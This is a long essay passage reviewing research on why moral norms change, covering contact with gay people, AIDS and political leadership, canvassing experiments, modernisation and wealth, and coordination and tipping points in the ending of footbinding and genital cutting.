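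Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, reduced this problem by questioning the same 1,378 people in 2008, 2014 and 2016 and comparing each person's answers over time, so that anything fixed about a person, such as their upbringing, cancels out. Gaining a gay friend or relative raised the estimated chance of supporting full marriage rights by more than 20 percentage points. Softening views could still lead to contact, since people who have become more accepting are more likely to hear that a cousin is gay. Lee and Mutz tried to allow for this statistically and still found an effect of contact, though only an experiment could be conclusive.

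Even if the whole effect is real, it explains only part of the change. The share of Lee and Mutz's panel with a gay friend or relative rose by about 7 points. Multiplying that by 20 per cent gives about 1.5 points of the panel's 13-point rise in support for same-sex marriage. Contact, falling religiosity and rising education together accounted for about 4 of the 13 points. A similar calculation from Rosenfeld's figures gives about 8 points, out of a 27-point rise between 1988 and 2008.

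These calculations leave out the effect of having a second or third gay friend, and of hearing a neighbour talk fondly about a gay son. Contact may therefore have had a larger effect than calculated. But it spread gradually, so it is a poor explanation for the sudden change around 1992.

### AIDS, politicians and the change of 1992

Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2019), in *Coming out in America*, propose that the AIDS epidemic changed the incentive to come out. Rosenfeld describes how gay men often couldn't visit a dying partner in hospital or inherit from him, and had to come out to raise money and campaign.

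They used a difference-in-difference comparison to test whether approval rose more in states with high AIDS rates than in states with low ones. This method removes the effect of anything that raised approval equally everywhere. As they explain on VoxEU, they divided states into three groups by AIDS rate and compared the 1970s, the 1980s and the 1990s. Approval rose more in high-AIDS states, but only in the 1990s, after the 1992 presidential election. They estimate that the change in approval in low-AIDS states between the 1970s and the 1990s would have been 50 per cent greater if those states had had the AIDS rate of high-AIDS states.

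The delay suggests that AIDS didn't soften opinion directly. In 1992 Bill Clinton campaigned on a promise to let gay people serve in the military, and a national argument about it followed. In a later version of the study, Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2025) date the start of the change to that argument and find that approval rose more where people had more exposure to the gay population. They also find that general growth in support for civil liberties can't explain the results. The comparison would still be misleading if high-AIDS states were more willing to follow Clinton for some other reason.

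Clinton may have changed minds himself. Rosenfeld argues that people follow political leaders most on subjects they have no experience of, and that before 1992 American leaders had always been hostile to gay people when they mentioned them at all. Kiley and Vaisey likewise attribute the lasting changes they found to the prominence of gay rights and to changes in leaders' positions, including Barack Obama's.

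In an experiment described on OUPblog, people in Appleton, Wisconsin, read a statement supporting same-sex marriage, either from LeRoy Butler, a former star of the Green Bay Packers football team, or from the rapper Jay-Z. Packers fans became much more supportive if the statement came from Butler, but the source made no difference for other people. This shift did not require meeting a gay person, and a statement from Butler against same-sex marriage might have reduced fans' support just as effectively.

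People can also support a right without approving of those who use it. *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* (2018) disputes the common view that growing comfort with gay relationships won the campaign for same-sex marriage. According to Rosenfeld, 41 per cent of people who thought gay sex "almost always wrong" in 2006 supported same-sex marriage. Contact with a gay friend could have led them to think that friend should be able to marry without changing their view of gay sex.

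### Conversations on the doorstep

Canvassing experiments avoid the problem that people choose their friends, because researchers randomly choose which voters have the conversation. In the first famous one, published in *Science* in 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a short talk with a gay canvasser raised support for same-sex marriage for months. The study became a fraud scandal, and the journal retracted it in 2015 after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in the data and LaCour failed to produce the original survey records.

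Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment in Florida, published in 2016 as *Durably reducing transphobia*. Canvassers talked to voters for about ten minutes and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice against transgender people fell and was still lower three months later. Both transgender and other canvassers reduced prejudice, so voters didn't need to meet a transgender person to change their attitudes.

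In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 6,869 voters. In the first, on immigration, arguments alone had no effect, but conversations that added a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories reduced hostility for at least four months. Such exchanges also worked in the other two experiments. The effects were small, at most about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the range past about 3 per cent of the population. The experiments are evidence that personal stories can have lasting effects, but they don't show how much of the change on same-sex marriage came from conversations like these.

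### The decline since 2022

Some people who changed their minds now seem to be changing them back. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls has fallen by six points since 2022, to 65 per cent. The latest poll questioned 1,001 adults, according to FOX 13's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). With samples of that size, the gap between two polls typically varies by about 2 points by chance, so the drop from 68 per cent in 2025 could be noise, but the fall since 2022 is probably real.

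Support fell most among Republicans, but people switching parties can't explain the national decline, because switching leaves the national figure unchanged. Generational replacement can't explain it either, because younger adults were still more supportive than older ones in Gallup's 2025 poll, so replacement should have raised support. Between 2002 and 2018, replacement added about half a point a year to acceptance of gay relationships. If it still does, and has a similar effect on support for same-sex marriage, it raised that support by about 2 points in these four years, while people changing their minds lowered it by about 8.

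The share of Republicans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points in the same four years, to 35 per cent, about the same as between 2005 and 2014. Most Republicans presumably still have the gay friends and relatives they had in 2022. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders attacked diversity programmes. Lee and Mutz found that Republicans' support for same-sex marriage grew faster than Democrats' between 2008 and 2016, when some Republican leaders were starting to accept it. If many Republicans followed their leaders then, they may be doing so again.

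American party politics may not be the whole explanation, since support for legal recognition of same-sex couples has also slipped in Ipsos's international polls.

Most of the American gain has survived. If people stopped changing their minds in either direction, and new generations were still more accepting than the ones they replaced, generational replacement at half a point a year would restore the lost 6 points in about twelve years. That could fail to happen if older people keep becoming less accepting, as they did between 1973 and 1991, when their shift cancelled out nearly everything replacement added.

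### Whom contact leaves out

People who have a gay friend notice his humanity and interests. They see that he is ordinary company, or that the law kept him from his partner's hospital bed. Such contact is a good way to correct false beliefs about a group, and gay people were unusually well placed to benefit from it because they are born into families of every class, religion and party. In Massachusetts, campaigners introduced state legislators to married same-sex couples from their own districts. Some of the legislators had never talked to an openly gay person. Opponents of gay rights lost even though they had far more money. In the early 1990s, their national organisations took in over ten times as much as the gay rights groups.

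Few other groups have this advantage. Rosenfeld reports that contact is less effective against racial prejudice, because people see someone's race at once and may judge everything else about them through it. Contact can do even less for groups that society keeps apart, such as prisoners in solitary confinement, or for foreigners a country's voters will never meet. People who will be born in 2200 can't tell us how our decisions will affect them. People often come to care about dogs by living with them, but few get to know pigs in this way.

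Living close to a group isn't enough to make people treat its members as equals. Slaveholders lived alongside the people they enslaved, and men lived with women for thousands of years without giving them the vote. Allport's theory allows for this because it requires contact on equal terms, but that means a group may need some equality before contact can help it gain more.

Contact can also mislead people when the person they know benefits from harming someone they don't. A farmer's niece can see that her uncle might lose his house if factory farming were banned. She may have had almost no contact with his pigs, so getting to know him better could easily make her less willing to support a ban, however much the pigs suffer.

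## Wealth and security

In the United States, new generations have come of age more accepting of homosexuality than the generations they replaced. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel think this is mainly because younger people grew up safer and richer. Their account is a form of modernisation theory, the view that economic development changes a society's culture in predictable ways. People value obedience, conformity and large families when they can't count on food, safety or their children's survival. As survival becomes secure, they put more weight on choice and equality.

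### Why security might change values

Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015), in *Emancipating Sexuality*, start from the idea that a freedom is worth little to someone with no options. A girl who will marry at sixteen, bear seven children and work her husband's land gains almost nothing from a legal right to choose her career. That right is far more useful where most children survive, families are small and schooling improves people's prospects. They add that people come to value what is useful in their circumstances, so support for freedom grows as people get more chances to use it.

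They expect security to have this effect on sexual matters only where it also weakens religion, which defends traditional rules about sex and family. They also expect security shared across a society to matter more than one person's advantage, because people grant freedoms to others more readily when others do the same for them. The young should respond most, since values become more fixed with age.

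Researchers call the resulting outlook emancipative values, which favour individual choice and equality over obedience and conformity. Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future is Democratic*, measures them with answers to the World Values Survey on four themes:

- Autonomy: people score for naming independence and imagination as qualities children should learn, and for leaving out obedience.
- Equality: people score for denying that men have more right to scarce jobs, make better political leaders or need university more than women do.
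- Choice: people score for saying that homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified.
- Voice: people score for giving priority to free speech and to ordinary people having more say.

Each theme is scored from 0 to 1, and the index is the average of the four. Someone who names independence and obedience but not imagination gets a third of a point for autonomy. If that person scores 0.8 for equality, 0.2 for choice and 0.5 for voice, their index is about 0.46.

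Alexander and colleagues used only the choice items, on which national averages ranged from 0.03 in Bangladesh to 0.80 in Sweden. They compared these averages with an index of life opportunities, which combines life expectancy, education, income, income equality and low fertility. Countries with more opportunities were more accepting. In fifty societies with surveys at least ten years apart, acceptance rose by an average of 0.10 over about 17 years. It rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of them and fell by more than 0.05 in five. An extra 0.1 on the opportunities index went with about 0.03 more acceptance, while growth in legal and political rights made no detectable difference.

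Younger cohorts were more accepting in every region of the world. In eleven rich societies surveyed in both 1981 and the late 2000s, people born in the same years had become more accepting as they aged, so this wasn't just youthful liberalism that wears off. Literacy and urbanisation during a cohort's upbringing predicted its later views much better than democracy did. The rise may be slowing, though. Research in the European Survey Research Association's programme found that the trend towards equality in attitudes to women levels off in the most recent cohorts, and more sharply in Islamic societies than in Western ones.

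Low fertility is awkward to include among the causes, because a society that accepts abortion and divorce may have fewer births as a result. Some of the link between opportunities and values could therefore come from values affecting fertility.

### Rich countries and rich people

Robin Hanson thinks wealth explains liberal values much better than moral learning does. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he draws on research that reduces differences between national cultures to two main factors, one of which closely follows average wealth. Richer nations score higher on this factor, nations' scores rise as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in score. The factor covers most of the opinions on Huemer's list. Yet within a nation, the people who hold these values most strongly are not richer on average.

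Hanson points out that fertility and saving also relate to wealth differently within societies than between them, which makes that last fact less of a problem for a theory based on wealth than it seems. Rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, though rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. Rich people save more than their neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones.

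Shared security, which Alexander and colleagues emphasise, could explain the pattern. In their data on 132,000 people, living in a secular society was associated with a much larger increase in sexual tolerance than being secular oneself. But the same pattern would appear if people copied their neighbours, whatever had made the neighbours liberal. Better-educated people were also somewhat more tolerant than others in the same country, so Hanson's point applies to money but not to every advantage that tends to come with it.

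Huemer objected that evolution could hardly have given people a gene for becoming liberal in rich societies, since almost all our ancestors were poor. Hanson replies that we rarely know how genes lead to values, and that a response to wealth needn't be useful today. He guesses that fear turned foragers into farmers with stricter rules, and that wealth reduces this fear and lets forager values return.

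Hanson argues that wealth shapes values more than values shape wealth, partly because wealth causes roads and televisions more than they cause wealth. That is a reasonable starting guess, but values could affect how people work, invest and educate their daughters in a way that televisions don't.

### Twenty years of everyday norms

If modernisation theory is right, people should also have become more relaxed about small matters, such as what people may do on a bus. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in ten situations, from a funeral to a party, on a six-step scale. For 22 societies in the main analysis, the researchers compared ratings of twelve of the behaviours with those another team had collected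 between 2000 and 2003.

| Behaviour | Average change in steps | Societies (of 22) where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Norms became more permissive overall, but by only 0.03 of a step after adjusting for age and sex. Differences between societies were far larger. The researchers scored each society on how much it prioritised harm, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. The gap between Ethiopia, the lowest scorer, and Sweden, the highest, corresponds to about 0.9 of a step in permissiveness. These priorities still predicted societies' norms after the researchers adjusted for income per person.

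As the theory predicted, people became stricter about behaviour they considered inconsiderate. But they also became stricter about vulgar behaviour, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people now see vulgarity as a way of upsetting others, and therefore as a kind of harm. That may be right, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Some changes may have little to do with morality. People rate behaviour as more appropriate when it is common, and wearing headphones on buses is much more common than it was in 2000.

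Both surveys used convenience samples with an average age of 27, and more than half of the participants were students. Two surveys also can't show whether change was steady. But the changes were very similar across societies, so they probably reflect something international.

### Countries that grew richer without liberalising

*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a critique of Welzel, includes data on 29 countries that Freedom House, which rates political rights, did not class as free in 1995. Their average index of emancipative values went from 0.35 in the first survey since 1990 to 0.36 in the latest. Almost all the growth in these values was in countries that were already free.

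| Country | First survey since 1990 | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Brazil | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Vietnam | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Singapore | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| China | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Bangladesh | 0.38 | 0.30 |

China is the hardest case for the theory, because income per person there grew roughly tenfold over the period. Singapore is richer than most Western countries but still scores well below the Western average of about 0.60. Welzel himself mentions Qatar and Jordan as exceptions, which he describes as depending on rents, meaning income from sources such as gas or foreign aid rather than their people's work.

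China's score fell while the country was growing richer. A defender could say that most Chinese adults grew up poor and that their children will be more liberal. Younger people in East Asia do hold more liberal views on sex. But if younger Chinese people are more liberal overall, generational replacement should already have raised the score. It could then have fallen only if people born in the same years became less liberal over time.

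Welzel's long-run charts show emancipative values rising almost everywhere, but for most years they rely on estimates. For example, he takes the views of Swedes born in 1960 as Sweden's views in 1995, when they were 35. He then lowers the score by up to about 0.002 for each year back, on the grounds that everyone has been growing more liberal. The critique's claim that this method would produce a rising trend from any data is slightly too strong, since a country whose young people were much less liberal than their elders would still show a fall. But the method turned several recorded declines into rises, and it shows Iran growing more liberal during the first decade of the Islamic Republic.

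Welzel checked his estimates against real scores where both exist and found a correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation could come from lasting differences between countries. Estimates that always put Sweden far above Pakistan would correlate strongly with the real scores even if they got the direction of change in both countries wrong.

### Whether values or growth came first

Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, found that secularisation came before economic growth, whereas growth should come first if wealth makes people liberal. They too used people's birth decades to reconstruct the past, for 109 countries, and compared the results with records of income per person. A rise of one standard deviation in secularisation predicted about $1,000 more income per person after ten years and $5,000 more after thirty. Income didn't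 predict later secularisation. Tolerance of things like divorce, abortion and homosexuality predicted growth even better, and once the researchers included it, secularisation added almost nothing to the prediction.

Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, extended the analysis to education, democracy and life expectancy. Secular values came before growth and secondary schooling, and tolerance of outsiders came before democracy. None of the four measures of development predicted later changes in values. The result for life expectancy fits especially poorly with the theory of Alexander and colleagues, in which longer lives come first.

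Alexander and colleagues had used similar surveys and concluded the opposite, that better conditions came before secular values. They measured early conditions by literacy and urbanisation, while Ruck and colleagues used income. Both could be right if schools and cities changed people's values first and economic growth followed.

The birth-decade method detects values that differ between generations, so it could also miss an effect of growth that changed people of all ages at once. In the United States, acceptance of homosexuality grew after 1991 more because people changed their minds than because younger generations replaced older ones. Ruck and colleagues ran simulations suggesting that slow changes of this kind don't overturn their results, and they found that values and growth changed in the same order whether they assumed that values form in childhood, the teens or the twenties. But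 they accept that something else could have changed both, and affected values sooner.

### What happens when incomes change

Experiments can show which change came first, though only for small groups and short periods. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* describes an experiment in which a non-profit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments left political preferences, trust in government and support for democracy largely unchanged. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients' warmth towards other racial groups rose by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, but their warmth towards their own group rose just as much, so they may just have been in a better mood.

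This is good evidence against the idea that money quickly makes adults liberal. It is weaker evidence against Inglehart and Welzel, who think values form early and depend on security that a whole society shares. The recipients were adults, their neighbours were no richer, and they knew the payments would end.

Studies have found conflicting effects of income on religion, the supposed link between security and sexual tolerance. Silveus and Stoddard (2020), in *Identifying the causal effect of income on religiosity*, used changes in an American tax credit for low-paid workers. Among people who attended services, an extra $1,000 a year led to about one fewer visit, from an average of 16, but had little effect on beliefs. Buser (2015), in *The Effect of Income on Religiousness*, found that cash payments in Ecuador made families go to church more often. Silveus and Stoddard suggest that results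 depend on what other help is available. Where a congregation is the only source of help in a crisis, people have a practical reason to attend, and a welfare state can remove that reason without changing their beliefs.

The best evidence on shared insecurity comes from Britain. Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *The Economic Origins of Authoritarian Values*, compared areas by how much Chinese imports had damaged local employment. To rule out purely British causes, they also predicted each area's exposure from Chinese exports to the United States. In 2017, people in harder-hit areas held more authoritarian values. Older surveys suggest that the areas had differed little in those values before China joined the world economy.

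But only one part of authoritarianism rose. People in those areas were more willing to see force used against rule-breakers, though they were no more conventional or submissive to authority. Under modernisation theory, we would expect obedience and conformity to rise too. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues think people became aggressive because they could no longer achieve the goals they had expected to reach, and suggest that jobs and training would help more than payments.

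### Insight or a change of preferences

Suppose that lasting, shared security makes people more liberal, even if income alone doesn't. Leuphana University Lüneburg's press release *New World Values Survey* (2023) describes the trend as "emancipatory moral progress". On this reading, fear narrows people's attention. A family one bad harvest from starvation can't spend much time considering whether obedience is good for its daughter. Security gives the family time to consider the question and notice something that was true all along.

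On the other reading, people have more than one set of preferences, and security changes which set they act on. Hanson's story about foragers and farmers fits this reading. Alexander and colleagues' theory largely does too, although they say that sexual emancipation might count as ethical progress. On their account, people value freedoms once those freedoms are useful to them, and male control of women's fertility was useful for continuing the family line when many children died, though the wives may have disagreed.

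Seeing how people's values change when they lose security would help to distinguish moral insight from switching. A doctor who loses her savings doesn't stop believing in germs, so if security gave people moral insight, they should keep most of it when times get hard. If security only switched their values, those values could switch back. In the British results, hardship made people more willing to use force, which fits switching, but their views on convention and obedience held steady. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were among the countries where life opportunities improved least after communism, and they became more religious. That also fits switching, though the end of official atheism is an obvious alternative explanation.

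Who benefits from the new values also helps show whether security makes people see more clearly or merely changes their preferences. If they see more clearly, they should become more concerned about prisoners, foreigners and animals, whose freedom is of no use to them. If only their preferences have changed, they should mostly favour freedoms they might use themselves. Sexual freedom has gained support fastest, while support for giving legal immigrants equal rights has fallen in many countries. Rich societies have also built factory farms on an enormous scale. But Alexander and colleagues cite research linking emancipative values with more trust in strangers and wider solidarity.

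Researchers could also ask people who have been both poor and well off. People who have risen out of poverty may think their new values are wiser, but we would expect that whether or not they are. It would be stronger evidence if people who had fallen into poverty still thought the values they held when well off were wiser.

On the insight reading, if prosperity ended, adults would keep their liberal views and could teach them to their children, though they might find those views harder to live by. On the switching reading, people would return to obedience and conformity, quickly if the switch depends on present fear, and over a generation or two if it depends on conditions in childhood.

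Prosperity could also continue while human labour lost its value. If security makes people liberal by reducing fear, a dependable income should keep them liberal whether or not they work. If it does so by bringing insight, they would have more time to think. But if people value freedoms for their usefulness, the right to choose a career might lose support because it would matter less, while the right to choose a partner would be as useful as ever. Parents would also have less reason to have few children and educate them for twenty years, which would remove one of the main supports for emancipative values in Alexander and colleagues' theory. Qatar is a partial precedent, since its citizens are rich although the country does not depend on their work, and its wealth has not made it liberal.

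## How norms spread by coordination, imitation and force

Wealth and security may change what people want, but people also follow norms they don't want because everyone around them does. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) reports a 1980 survey by Raqiya Abdalla of 110 Somali university students about female genital cutting. Although 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men thought the practice should end, 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned to have their own daughters cut. Abdalla wrote that "no one dares to be the first to abandon it."

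These students weren't necessarily confused. A father may want all cutting to stop and still expect that an uncut daughter won't find a husband. His best choice depends on what other families do, which makes this a coordination problem. The standard example is driving, where either side of the road works as long as everyone uses the same one. A coordination norm can last without the punishment that sustained the useless rule in Boyd and Richerson's model, because anyone who drives on the wrong side risks a crash.

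### Why a disliked norm can last and then collapse

Suppose all ten families in a village bind their daughters' feet. They would all rather stop, but they worry about finding husbands for their daughters, so each family will stop only after a certain number of others have. That number is the family's threshold.

In East Village the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The family with a threshold of 0 stops without waiting for anyone. The family with a threshold of 1 then follows, which is enough for the family with a threshold of 2, and eventually all ten have stopped.

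West Village is the same, except that one family has a threshold of 2 instead of 1, which raises the average threshold from 4.5 to 4.6. One family stops, but no other family will act on a single example, so nine continue footbinding. A visitor would probably conclude that East Village had rejected footbinding and West Village approved of it, even though every family in both villages wanted to stop.

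Suppose the two families in West Village with a threshold of 2 promise each other to stop. Each can count the other and the family that has already stopped, which meets its threshold. Once these three have stopped, the family with a threshold of 3 follows, and the practice ends. A tipping point is the share of people who must adopt a new norm before the rest find it in their interest to follow. In West Village it is two families in ten.

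The same arithmetic applies to taking up footbinding. If no family bound feet and the thresholds for starting ran from 0 to 9, one fashionable family could lead the whole village to adopt the practice.

People may also misjudge how many others would like to stop. In a study published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. In private, 87 per cent said yes, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure, and offered all the men a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed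 men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives, though the study found no clear difference in how many had started one.

The researchers had only told the men what their neighbours thought, without giving them any argument for women having jobs. This brought behaviour closer to private opinion, which is an improvement if private opinion is better than the public norm. In a town where most people secretly favoured driving out a minority, the same method could do great harm.

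### The end of footbinding

Chinese mothers began binding their daughters' feet when the girls were about six. They bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot in a tight bandage for years. By one estimate that Mackie cites, perhaps one girl in ten died. The custom lasted about a thousand years. China's Manchu rulers banned it in 1665, with intimidating penalties, but failed to stop it. Yet it later disappeared quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural county south of Beijing, binding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

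Mackie thinks footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, so even parents who hated the custom followed it. Reformers told people that the rest of the world didn't bind girls' feet and explained the advantages of natural feet. They also formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Missionaries started the first of these societies in 1874, and a Chinese society that set up its headquarters in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

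The promise about sons was essential because it gave members' daughters a supply of husbands. A pledge society can therefore survive before it reaches the tipping point. Suppose that in a district of 1,000 families, 150 are enough for members to find good matches among themselves, but 300 would have to stop binding before everyone else followed. A society of 150 can keep persuading others that binding is harmful. As outsiders come to dislike binding more, they need to see fewer families stop before they stop too. If the tipping point falls from 300 to 140, the society's 150 families are already enough, and the rest of the district follows.

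Modernisation explains this timing less well. Footbinding ended in the cities between about 1895 and 1912, yet parents still arranged more than half of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938. Greater wealth might even have spread the custom, since a missionary in 1865 expected that nearly all Chinese women would have bound feet within a generation or two if it weren't for poverty.

Mackie suggested that pledges could also end genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal had already devised the same kind of pledge without having heard of his theory. It had worked in the village of Malicounda and was spreading to others.

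Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), think instead that mothers bound girls' feet to make them sit still and work. Village families depended on selling thread, cloth and other things that girls made by hand, and Bossen and Gates argue that the custom died out once factories had made this work worthless. They base this on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly women. The reviewer Lin Jiao notes that they find the same cause in Ding County, another name for Tinghsien, so supporters of both theories cite the same famous case.

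One woman whom Bossen and Gates interviewed was seven when her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field. Her mother told her that nobody would want her with such big feet, then made her walk home, sit down and spin.

The largest surveys give more support to the theory about work. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed interviews with 7,683 women from 12 inland provinces. Of the women born before 1943, 57 per cent had once had bound feet. In Sichuan, girls who did handwork for sale had about 1.6 times the odds of having their feet bound, after adjusting for county, birth year, family wealth and literacy. The estimate for the other provinces was about the same but less certain. It made no difference whether a woman had heard as a girl that binding was illegal. Many women took off their bindings to avoid a fine and put them back on afterwards.

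This is good evidence that the bans did little in these villages. It is weaker evidence against the pledge societies, since knowing about a ban is different from having neighbours who have promised to stop. But Gates had also told Mackie that hardly any of her respondents remembered hearing campaigners' arguments, which suggests that the societies didn't reach most villages directly. Mackie replied that the societies may have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite.

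Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also cite earlier findings that bound feet made no significant difference to most women's marriage prospects in the early twentieth century, though the women believed otherwise. False expectations can sustain a convention just as well as true ones, so these findings are less damaging to Mackie's account than they look. But the belief seems to have outlasted the custom, which is awkward for that account. Jiao, by contrast, criticizes Bossen and Gates because their analysis measures girls' work but not marriage, and so can't show which mattered more.

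Evidence from Taiwan suggests that both campaigns and new work for women helped reduce foot-binding. In *Sweet Unbinding*, Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021) report that the share of women there with bound feet fell from about 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920. Early campaigns by the Japanese colonial government and local elites had discouraged parents from binding young girls' feet, but few grown women unbound their own until a boom in sugar cane created work for them in the fields. Where the share of land under cane was one standard deviation higher, the share of women who had unbound their feet was about 19 percentage points higher. Townships that chose to grow cane might have been unusual in other ways, so the researchers also used the routes of railways that carried only cane to predict where cane growing would expand.

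The same study tested the marriage theory. The Hoklo and the Hakka, Taiwan's two largest ethnic groups, often intermarried, but only the Hoklo bound their daughters' feet. Hoklo women were less likely to have bound feet where more Hakka lived, as expected if parents were responding to what local husbands wanted. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, reach a similar conclusion about China as a whole. They find that binding was more common where men had more chances to rise in society, which increased competition for husbands, and less common where losing women's labour cost more.

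The two theories fit together fairly well. When handwork lost its value, families had less reason to bind their daughters' feet and would have needed to see fewer other families stop before they stopped too. Coordination then explains why the custom vanished instead of slowly becoming less common. Neither explanation requires people to have become more sensitive to girls' pain. That pain had been a good reason to stop for a thousand years, but the custom ended when thread became cheap, or when enough parents felt sure of finding husbands for their daughters.

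### How large a minority it takes

Tipping points are hard to measure in history because nobody knows people's thresholds. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) instead put 194 people into ten online groups and repeatedly paired them at random within each group. Both members of a pair saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to always use the same alternative name.

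This committed minority failed in the five groups where it made up less than 25 per cent, and by the end only 6 per cent of the other members were using the name it promoted. It won over most of the others in the five groups where it made up between 25 and 31 per cent. In one case, a single extra person turned failure into success.

A quarter of the group can be enough because people judge by their recent experience. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 partners and chose the name most of those partners had used. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name and nobody else does, the chance that at least 7 of someone's 12 partners used it is about 1.4 per cent. If the minority is 15 per cent, the chance is less than 0.1 per cent. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely, so occasional converts can start a cascade in one group, but in another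 they can drift back to the old name before that happens.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent isn't a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to the old name, while people outside the experiment often care about their customs. The experiment also shows that a norm's content may matter little, since no name for the face was better than any other. The researchers note that governments could use the same dynamics, and cite reports that China pays people to steer conversations on social media.

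Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, ran a larger test in which one option became better. They studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, paired students chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the payoffs changed for one student at a time until everyone would have earned more from green. If a pair chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was higher for the student whose colour was rare.

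In their model, a person abandons the old norm once the share of others who have done so reaches:

f = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b / p

Here b is the benefit of the preferred colour, p is the maximum penalty, and γ is how many rounds sooner the person thinks the change would come if they switched. The tipping point is the value of f when γ is 0, meaning that the person expects to make no difference. If b is 14 per cent of p, the tipping point is 0.5 − 0.07, or 43 per cent. If b is 40 per cent of p, it is 30 per cent.

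Under the formula, a person will also go first if f is zero or less. When b is 14 per cent of p, that requires a γ of about 6.1, and by the researchers' estimates of how γ varies, only about 1 person in 100 is that optimistic. When b is 40 per cent of p, a γ of 1.5 is enough, and by the same estimates just over half of people have a γ at least that high.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed norm |
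|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Students could state their preference in a poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Students learned what others usually came to prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Students saw others' choices sooner | 43% | 1 of 6 |

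Everyone in the baseline groups knew that preferences were shifting towards green, but the groups still failed to change. So false beliefs about what others want, like those in Riyadh, aren't the only thing that keeps a bad norm going. People also need some sign that others will act. A poll provided that sign, but faster news of what others were doing mostly showed that nobody had moved. When students set the penalty themselves, they tended to raise it, particularly after a mismatch had cost them money. Most of those who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

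Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed research on minorities that became majorities. The average tipping point was 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in empirical work, ranging from 10 to 43 per cent. These averages cover only cases where norms tipped, so they don't show how often a minority of 25 per cent fails to change the norm. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* argues that the usual coordination model makes tipping look too easy because everyone in it has the same preferences. In a real population, a campaign may win over everyone who was nearly persuaded and then stall, as in West Village.

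American opinion on same-sex marriage suggests that the 25 per cent figure should not be applied widely. Support had passed that level by 1996, but it then rose gradually for decades instead of tipping. Most people can hold an opinion about other people's marriages without matching their neighbours, so there was less need to coordinate.

### Parties and status

People also copy others when they don't need to coordinate. In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Macy and colleagues asked more than 4,500 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans about issues on which neither party had a well-known position. In some groups, participants answered alone. In others, run in parallel, they could see whether Democrats or Republicans who had answered earlier were more likely to agree.

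The parties disagreed much more in the groups where people could see this. But which party supported a proposal often differed from one group to another. If the first few Democrats in a group happened to like a proposal, later Democrats tended to support it and Republicans to oppose it. Someone who had seen only that group could easily have come up with a reason why the proposal naturally appealed to Democrats.

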